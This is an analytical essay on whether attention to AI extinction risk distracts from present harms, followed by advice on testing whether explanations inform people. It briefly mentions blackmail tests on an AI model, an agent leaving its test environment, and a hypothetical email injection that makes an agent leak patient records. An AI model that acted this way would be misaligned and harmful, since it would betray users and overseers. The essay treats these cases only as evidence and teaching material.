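Reporters may be criticized for covering a future AI risk even if they leave out killer robots, usually on the grounds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Nordmann made an early version of this distraction claim when he called ethical concern a scarce resource, and some experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* applied it to AI before ChatGPT appeared. One of them said that the wonderful stories in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't show that it is the greatest risk.

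### Four versions of the claim

People who complain of distraction can mean any of four things, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

| What attention to existential risk might reduce | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about biased decisions or fraud |
| News space | Newspapers publish less about present harms than they otherwise would |
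| Money | Funders move grants and staff away from work on present harms |
| Lawmaking | Legislators drop or delay rules on present harms because they are busy with future ones |

A country's voters could stay as worried as before about biased hiring software while the only officials able to regulate it spend a year preparing a summit on the risk of human extinction from AI.

A front page has a fixed size, and a parliament has a limited number of days for debate. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema argued that people and institutions also have finite attention, and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which concerns lose attention when a new one gains it. Concern about extinction could displace concern about biased software or about something unrelated to AI, or it could make people more curious about everything AI does.

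### The case for the claim

In June 2023, about a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The philosopher Price (2024) quotes its main arguments in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

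Price replies, much as Roache did to Nordmann, that a terrible enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Anyone who wants to dismiss a risk of extinction therefore needs very good evidence that it is negligible, and he doubts that the editors had any. This is a strong answer to the dismissal, but it shows only that the risk deserves some attention, not how much of a newspaper page or a regulator's budget it should get.

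An earlier reply to a different warning was more specific about what people were neglecting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a response from Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, that synthetic media were spreading prejudice and false information, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They thought the letter addressed none of this, which is slightly too strong, since it did ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda.

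The "Stochastic Parrots" response to the letter also objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". It argued that such language makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. This objection applies even if coverage of future risks takes no attention away from present harms, because an article that describes a machine acting on its own could make it harder for readers to see who is accountable.

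*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Arvind Narayanan co-wrote, questions the urgency by pointing to a pandemic and a war that were already under way. It also asks whether the people who signed the statement on extinction believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it argues, the signatories who ran AI companies should have shut down their data centres at once. The question is awkward for those executives, but a danger can be urgent before it is close if the safeguards take years to build.

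Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that alarmed critics often advertise the technology they criticise, because they accept a company's boasts about its product and only replace hope with fear. A campaigner who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, tells advertisers what the app's owner wants them to hear. Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", and Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses it in connection with AI. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he has since complained that researchers who deplore the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

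His argument also applies to some warnings about the near future. Someone who claims that AI will abolish half of all office jobs by next summer may be repeating a sales pitch, even though the claim isn't about extinction. Reporters can avoid criti-hype about both near and distant harms by checking whether a system can do what its makers and critics both say it can.

### What headlines about extinction did to public concern

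The first version of the claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can show people different headlines and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this with 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

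Participants in one group read five headlines about existential risks, each with the opening lines of an article. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Across the experiments, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

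The table shows, in points, how much the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. A dash means the experiment did not include the measure.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
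| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark the three results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, an average of three or four would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

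The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently lower any rating of immediate risks, and in February they raised one. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in June, when there were more participants and each rated every statement instead of one per category. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall among those participants was probably very small. However, the June experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out a real effect in Britain.

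In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes, but the main ratings support a narrower claim. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms and more capable of doing so, but they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. Someone who really pictured human extinction would almost certainly consider it more significant than biased software, so some people may have been imagining a smaller disaster, or may already have rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale, leaving little room to rate extinction higher.

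Participants could also give every risk a 10, so the ratings never forced them to choose. They answered after reading five headlines, so the results can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. An article that tells readers to stop worrying about bias might also have a different effect from one that just describes another danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects most of the distraction argument, but accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms.

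The experiments do not settle the other three versions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple claim about individuals, but not as evidence about how institutions set agendas or allocate money, expertise and regulators' time. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

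### News space, money and searches

University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a summary of a paper by academic ethicists, blames technology leaders and the reporters who invite their predictions for the distraction. To test this claim, researchers would have to decide what to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper publishes 40 articles about AI in a month, 30 of them about present harms. A year later it publishes 100 in a month, with 60 about present harms and 20 about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 75% to 60%, which supports the claim, but the number of such articles has doubled, which counts against it.

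Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance collected several other indicators. The researcher, whose own work was closer to existential risk than to present harms, considered each kind of evidence weak on its own. One analysis used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, allowing for interest in AI generally. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the critic Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer searches for "AI ethics" and copyright. The other ten estimates were too uncertain to show a direction. The clearest decrease was for copyright, at about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, but searches for copyright still rose overall in 2023.

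The review also listed grants to organisations that work on present harms. The grants cover different periods, so they are easiest to compare per year.

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($0.44 million a year) |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.10 million over 2 years ($0.55 million a year) |
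| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over 2 years ($0.18 million a year) |

These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, at least from these two foundations. They don't show what the organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, and foundations often take months to approve a grant. The list also includes $1 million from MacArthur to DAIR in 2021, but no follow-up grant in 2023. More recent announcements, like the table, suggest that funding has not collapsed. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects areas such as jobs, education and democracy.

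A fall in any of these numbers wouldn't have proved the claim either, because two things can change together without one causing the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes, for example, that ChatGPT brought new interest and investment to generative AI, which in turn led to more concern about existential risk.

Newer search data suggest that interest in present harms and interest in future risks may even reinforce each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined worldwide Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same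 time. The researchers think the story also caused this second rise, though search data can't establish that.

### Whether other rules lost out

The best evidence for the version about lawmaking comes from Britain. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the summit in November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unexpected advances in capability and loss of control, and the fourth with effects on society such as unfairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems like discrimination. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Britain's main federation of trade unions, called the summit a missed opportunity. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration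 by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promises to protect human rights, but such promises require no spending. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 it announced £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI.

That month the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar complaint. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), criticised the government for concentrating on a narrow view of AI safety, as SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) explains. The committee wanted more work on near-term security and social risks, and it warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. But it also wanted ministers to do more to help Britain benefit from AI. Antoniou's summary, *The House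 of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024), mentions the fear of missed opportunities immediately after the criticism of AI safety. Critics who cite the committee in support of the distraction claim should mention that it wanted some of the attention to go to AI's benefits.

The government decided against a new AI law in March 2023, before the statement on extinction and the announcement of the summit, so interest in existential risk can't explain that decision. That interest may have made the decision easier to keep, because hosting a summit makes a government appear to be acting on AI.

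Elsewhere, officials often wrote both kinds of rule together.

| Decision | Future risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the most powerful models had to report the results of safety tests | Federal agencies had to act on discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights |
| EU AI Act, adopted June 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Bans on practices such as social scoring, and duties for systems that companies use in hiring or lending |
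| California laws, autumn 2025 | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Operators of companion chatbots must have procedures for users who talk about suicide |

In 2023, EU negotiators added most of the rules on general-purpose models and kept the proposal's existing duties for hiring and lending. California's record is more mixed because the governor vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work. He said the bill was too broad, and did not argue that catastrophic risks mattered more.

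In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction claim and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished between effects on individual opinion and effects on the groups that influence policy, and believed events had supported neither. One of his reasons was that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had benefited from each other's work since the American order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

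The Paris summit in February 2025 offers a rough test in the other direction. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more room to work, culture, investment and AI for the public good. If existential risk had been holding back rules on present harms, those rules should have made more progress once it moved down the agenda. About 60 countries signed a non-binding statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. President Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order in January, including its provisions on both discrimination and safety tests. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk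 systems in July 2026, the aim was also to simplify regulation.

In these cases, the rules on present harms lost ground to worries about growth and competition. Critics on both sides of the distraction debate tend to overlook this. These are only a few cases, though, and nobody can observe what Britain would have done in 2023 without the Bletchley summit.

The two kinds of rule often go together partly because the dangers overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The essay in Noema adds that an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons would probably be more dangerous if it were unreliable than if it were brilliant.

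The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a real company and was also evidence about how more capable agents might escape control. A rule that makes developers report such incidents would help with both present harms and future risks. The official response could test the claim that attention to future risks distracts from present harms, but it is early to judge. Relevant evidence includes whether regulators assign new staff to AI agents or take them from teams that deal with fraud and discrimination, and whether legislators delay other bills to make time.

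### Messages that make people act

Campaigners have a different reason to focus on present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each participant saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set.

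On average, messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came close behind and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked fourth of the six themes. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

This method forces people to choose, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a representative. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, so a different sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's position too.

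Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public over a danger that was certainly deadly. They think people could connect the film with memories of Hiroshima and the Second World War.

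Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about jobs, but a campaigner who can send only one message would probably do better to write about jobs. Neither study measured whether people learnt anything.

Mobilising people and informing them can require different choices. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a vivid story about a suicide to make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but still consider these stories useful for raising the importance people give to AI "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner may accept that, but a reporter who used the story in the same way would create a mistaken belief. To avoid this, the reporter would have to give the number of known cases or say that nobody knows how many there are.

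The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could then reduce catastrophic risks as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes the strategy as a way to create the conditions for regulatory change. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, since a campaign gains nothing from misjudging its own messages, but it does explain why the researchers tested what persuades people rather than what people understand. Their strategy also reverses the distraction claim, because people who worry about extinction are deliberately drawing attention to present harms.

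### Starting from the decision

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023) for talking about both present harms and future risks. A reporter with 850 words must still decide how to divide them, and an equal split would be arbitrary. She can begin by writing down what decision her readers face and how long its effects will last. A danger belongs in the article if knowing about it could change that decision, and it needs more space if readers are unlikely to understand it already.

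An article about a city council's plan to buy software that flags benefit claims as suspicious doesn't need to mention extinction. But if readers are about to vote on how far AI companies may automate their own research, an article for them may have to be mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The table applies the rule to two other audiences. The bill in it is invented, and the numbers are a starting point.

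| | School lesson for 15-year-olds | Briefing for members of a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | When to believe a chatbot, and what to tell it | Whether a regulator may inspect AI developers and require them to report incidents |
| How long it matters | Weeks or months, then again when the pupils can vote | Ten years or more |
| What the audience already believes | 5 minutes | – |
| How the systems work | 15 minutes | 150 words |
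| Present harms | 20 minutes | 350 words |
| Future risks | 10 minutes | 350 words |
| Choices about money and staff | – | 150 words |
| Total | 50 minutes | 1,000 words |

Most of the lesson should go to present systems, because the pupils will use what they learn about them the same evening. They can ask a chatbot about a subject they know well, look for mistakes, and then discuss why a companion chatbot might agree with everything they say. The teacher should keep the last ten minutes for one future scenario, because within a few years the pupils will be voters facing decisions about systems that nobody has described to them. The class could ask what would have to happen before the scenario came true, and who could prevent each step. A teacher who runs out of time should move the scenario to another lesson rather than mention extinction in the final minute, when there is no time for questions.

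The members of parliament need more information about future risks because the law may outlast several generations of AI models. For each future risk, the briefing should state the conditions it depends on and how long a safeguard would take to build. The part on present harms should say which ones existing laws already cover, since a new power to inspect developers adds little where the police or a data protection authority can already act.

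The last 150 words of the briefing address the version of the distraction claim that members can act on. Suppose the regulator would have 20 inspectors. Incident reports would help all of them, whether the incident was a fraud or an AI agent that left its test environment. But if eight inspectors test the most capable models, only 12 are left to handle complaints from people unfairly rejected by hiring software. The briefing should give those numbers and the cost of hiring eight more inspectors.

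## Testing whether an explanation or a warning has informed people

Many teachers who give the 50-minute lesson, and many officials who send out the 1,000-word briefing, check whether it worked by asking people if they found it useful. People usually say yes, perhaps out of politeness. To find out whether people learnt anything, teachers and officials have to decide in advance what the lesson or briefing should change.

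### Four things a text can change

After reading about AI risk, people may know more, worry more or feel more certain. They may also become better at judging systems that the text didn't mention.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | When a chatbot answers without searching the web, where does the answer come from? |
| Concern | How worried are you that companies will lose control of AI systems? |
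| Confidence | How sure are you of the answer you just gave? |
| Judgement of new cases | An AI agent sorts a dental practice's email into folders but can't send anything. Could a stranger's email make it send out patients' records? |

The questions about knowledge and new cases have right answers, but questions about concern do not. Greater concern is an improvement for someone who had overlooked a serious danger, but a setback for someone who was already too worried. Confidence is useful only if it matches how often a person is right.

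A text can easily raise readers' concern and confidence without teaching them anything. Suppose the reporter wrote: "Even the people who build AI admit they don't understand it. Some of them fear it could kill us all. Time is running out." A reader could finish this more worried and more certain, yet still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. "Relax, it's just autocomplete" could leave the same reader less worried and just as certain, also without teaching them anything.

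*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.51 among people who had watched a video and 2.44 among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who had watched a video were more confident in their ratings, at 4.95 against 4.47. Only the companion video clearly changed the ratings, raising the average to 2.76.

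### Human-like wording and outright warnings

Critics argue that anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or characteristics to a machine, gives people a mistaken picture of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it changes readers' opinions. In the study, 815 people in the United States, none with a background in computer science, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

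Four of the five packets were neutral explanations, two about language models and two about systems that recommend films or products. For each subject, one packet used human-like wording and the other avoided it. For example, people given the human-like packet on language models read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which 97 people read, contained warnings: extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests.

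The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues' 13 measures covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

An ordinary significance test can't support a claim of no difference, because a test may miss an effect simply for lack of participants. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

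Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect ÷ probability of the results if there is none

A factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the opposite. Hou and colleagues treat factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive and factors above 10 as strong evidence of an effect. For AI's effect on society, the results were 8.2 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should now give "no difference" a probability of 8.2 ÷ 9.2, or 89%.

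The calculation also requires an assumption about how large any effect would be. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical size of half a point on a five-point scale. A smaller assumed effect is harder to distinguish from no effect. When they halved the assumed size, the factor in favour of no difference in trust in safety testing among readers of the language model packets fell from 3.1 to 1.7, which is inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a small one that might build up over years of reading.

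The warnings did change some opinions. People viewed AI's effect on society less positively and trusted safety testing less, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. The first factor means that the evidence for a change is strong, not that the change was large.

These factors compare the warning group only with its own earlier answers. That is a problem for safety testing and loss of control, because the questions changed. For example, people first said whether AI systems can influence opinions, and later whether people may become unable to turn advanced systems off, which is harder to agree with. Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so their published averages allow a fairer comparison with the people who read neutral explanations.

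| Average on a five-point scale | Change in the four neutral groups | Change in the warning group |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Trust in safety testing | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Concern about losing control | −0.29 to −0.75 | −0.14 |

Concern about losing control fell in every group, probably because of the harder questions, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings. The warnings may therefore have raised this concern too, although the before-and-after comparison within that group was inconclusive. The gap between groups in trust in safety testing is also wider than the fall within the warning group. Hou and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences between groups.

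The paper claims that people who read the warnings then described a chatbot in more human-like terms. It calls the evidence strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.671 is inconclusive by its own thresholds, so either the number or the description is wrong.

The experiment doesn't show whether anyone learnt anything. People answered nine questions about the articles, but Hou and colleagues used the answers only to exclude those who got fewer than seven right. The questions tested memory of the text, and nobody answered them before reading. Lower trust in safety testing might be an improvement in a reader who has learnt that models may recognise tests, but a reader who decides that tests are worthless has gone too far, and an average can't separate the two.

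Chen's companion video changed people's beliefs, but the human-like wording in Hou's packets did not. This may be because the video made different claims about language models, while Hou's paired packets had the same content. This suggests that reporters should worry more about what they claim than about whether their wording is human-like. But Hou's packets were sober explanations, so the result doesn't justify a headline such as "AI refuses to die".

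### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

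About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
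|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject.)

The paper's abstract gives the median instead, which rose from 50% to 70%. This sounds more dramatic, but people chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, so it could only jump by 20 points or stay where it was. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

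Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.80 points on average. Kestin and Soares suggest that people changed their beliefs and felt greater clarity. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern in people who hadn't followed the argument. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test knowledge. For such a test, attendees could have written down the steps from more capable AI to extinction, or the objection they found strongest.

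There was also no control group, such as people who attended a different talk. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about this book, and their average estimate before the event was already far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. They answered anonymously, but may still have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The speaker co-wrote the paper with the man who had questioned him on stage, so neither was a disinterested judge of whether the event had worked.

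Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, one of which was that training on human data might help language models understand human values. Only two experts changed their answers, so this explanation is little more than a guess. It is less surprising that the experts' answers didn't move upwards, since many of them, like Field's respondents, had probably made up their minds already.

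### Showing people that the answers vary

A teacher can also show pupils that a language model can answer the same question in different ways, because it usually picks its words partly by chance. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether seeing this variation would correct undue trust and make the model seem less human. They showed 19 people at a university one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question, and gave them questionnaires after each.

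The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed, but with only 19 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. In interviews, some people drew sensible conclusions. One said they were inclined to trust the model when it gave a single answer, while a set of different answers suggested that it "has no idea what it's talking about". Another participant treated agreement as proof and would not even check Google if the main answer stayed the same. A third took a variety of answers as a sign of how much the model knew.

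Agreement among a model's responses is poor proof that they are correct, as one of the paper's examples shows. In a puzzle, Keira is the oldest in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and each has a brother. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses begin by naming Keira. A teacher who uses this demonstration should therefore include a question that the model usually gets wrong. Otherwise pupils may learn to assume that the most common answer is correct.

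### Tests of what people do afterwards

People's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable, so some researchers have measured what people do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or play a language model in training, choosing the next word and later the better of two answers. A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to donate to charity, give money for no particular cause, or choose a featured hotel.

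The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the role-play. This doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. If half the comparison group had given in (odds of 1 to 1), a 42% reduction in odds would mean that about 37% of the role-play group did (odds of 0.58 to 1). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 65% for the reduction.

Giving in less often isn't always better judgement, since one of the requests was for a real charity. The role-play also included examples of manipulation, so the situations were not entirely new to the people who had done it. But the experiment shows why a comparison group matters. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who did the role-play, and almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, among people who watched the history video. Without the second group, Fan and colleagues might have attributed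 the fall to the role-play.

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) reports a similar problem with knowledge. People who learnt from interactive simulations improved on three topics, but their scores, adjusted for earlier ones, were not significantly better than those of people who had read simpler material. Improvement on a quiz also may not carry over to more general tests. According to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on an American robotics course did better on quizzes after each unit but not on two general tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, so the general tests might have missed a modest gain.

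The best result on unfamiliar material comes from a second experiment by Chen and colleagues. They showed 604 people the same videos, or none, and then gave them eight difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot. Half the answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched the video about machines accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, and they accepted the consistent answers about as often as anyone else. So they had become slightly better at noticing contradictions, rather than less trusting of the chatbot in general. The video didn't change how often people accepted the chatbot's answers overall, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect.

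### A better test

Researchers could combine the strengths of these experiments in one that randomly assigns each participant to read a technical explanation, a future scenario, both or neither. The explanation could be the 150-word account of how a chatbot works, and the scenario could be 150 words on how an AI agent might cause a blackout. Participants given only one of these texts would also read an unrelated 150-word article, and those given neither would read two. Everyone should read 300 words because otherwise the group with both texts would also spend the most time reading.

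Afterwards, participants would answer knowledge questions, say how sure they were of each answer, rate their concern and judge several unfamiliar cases. The researchers could reuse questions from earlier surveys or from a validated test such as the one in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025).

Test cases should come in pairs, one dangerous and one safe. An agent that sorts a dental practice's email but has no way to send anything can't leak the practice's records. If it can also reply to messages, an instruction hidden in a stranger's email might make it send them out. Someone who is only frightened will call both versions dangerous. The last column in this table of invented results measures judgement.

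| What people read | Say the agent that can reply could leak records (right) | Say the agent that can't send anything could leak them (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Scenario only | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Explanation only | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Researchers who used only the dangerous case would conclude that the scenario had taught people the most. Using both cases shows that it made people more suspicious but no better at telling a risky system from a safe one.

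The researchers should test everyone again several weeks later with new cases, since people may remember the old ones. Hoes and Gilardi, like most researchers in this field, did no such follow-up. Researchers should also keep everyone in the analysis, including people who seem to have read badly. Hou's reading test excluded 38 of the 200 people who read one of the language model packets but only 3 of the 100 who read the warnings. Uneven exclusions can make the groups differ, even though a computer assigned people to them at random.

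### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in correct answers from 28%, the share who chose word prediction in the Searchlight survey, to 38%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

How much a percentage varies by chance depends on the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones. This is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016 for one group and 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356 for the other, or 0.4372 in total. To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, about 80% of samples will reach the threshold. The number of people in each group is therefore:

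n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4372 ÷ (0.38 − 0.28)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4372 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 343

Four groups of 343 need 1,372 people in all. If a quarter of them don't return for the follow-up, the researchers have to start with 343 ÷ 0.75, or about 458, in each group and 1,832 in all. The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the rise.

| Rise in correct answers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
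| 28% to 33% | 1,326 |
| 28% to 38% | 343 |
| 28% to 48% | 89 |

The calculation covers a comparison between two groups, such as people who read an explanation and people who read neither text. Researchers may also want to know whether people learn more from an explanation when they read a scenario with it, as the middle position would suggest. Chance variation in all four groups affects that result, so researchers would need about twice as many people in each group to detect a ten-point difference.

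### Signs of failure

Before they start, the researchers should write down which results would count as failure, because almost any result can look like success afterwards. They could interpret more concern as people recognizing a danger, and less concern as people calming down.

| Result | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises but correct answers don't | The text sounded convincing but didn't teach the mechanism |
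| People call the safe cases more dangerous too | They became more afraid, not better at judging |
| People can repeat the text but can't judge a new case | They memorised the example |
| More people say that a system that predicts words can't do harm | The explanation falsely reassured them |
| More people say that disaster is certain, or that the scenario has already happened | They missed the conditions in the scenario |
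| Knowledge is gone after a few weeks but the concern remains | They remember the feeling and not the reason |
| People who read neither text improve just as much | Taking the test taught them, or they learnt elsewhere |

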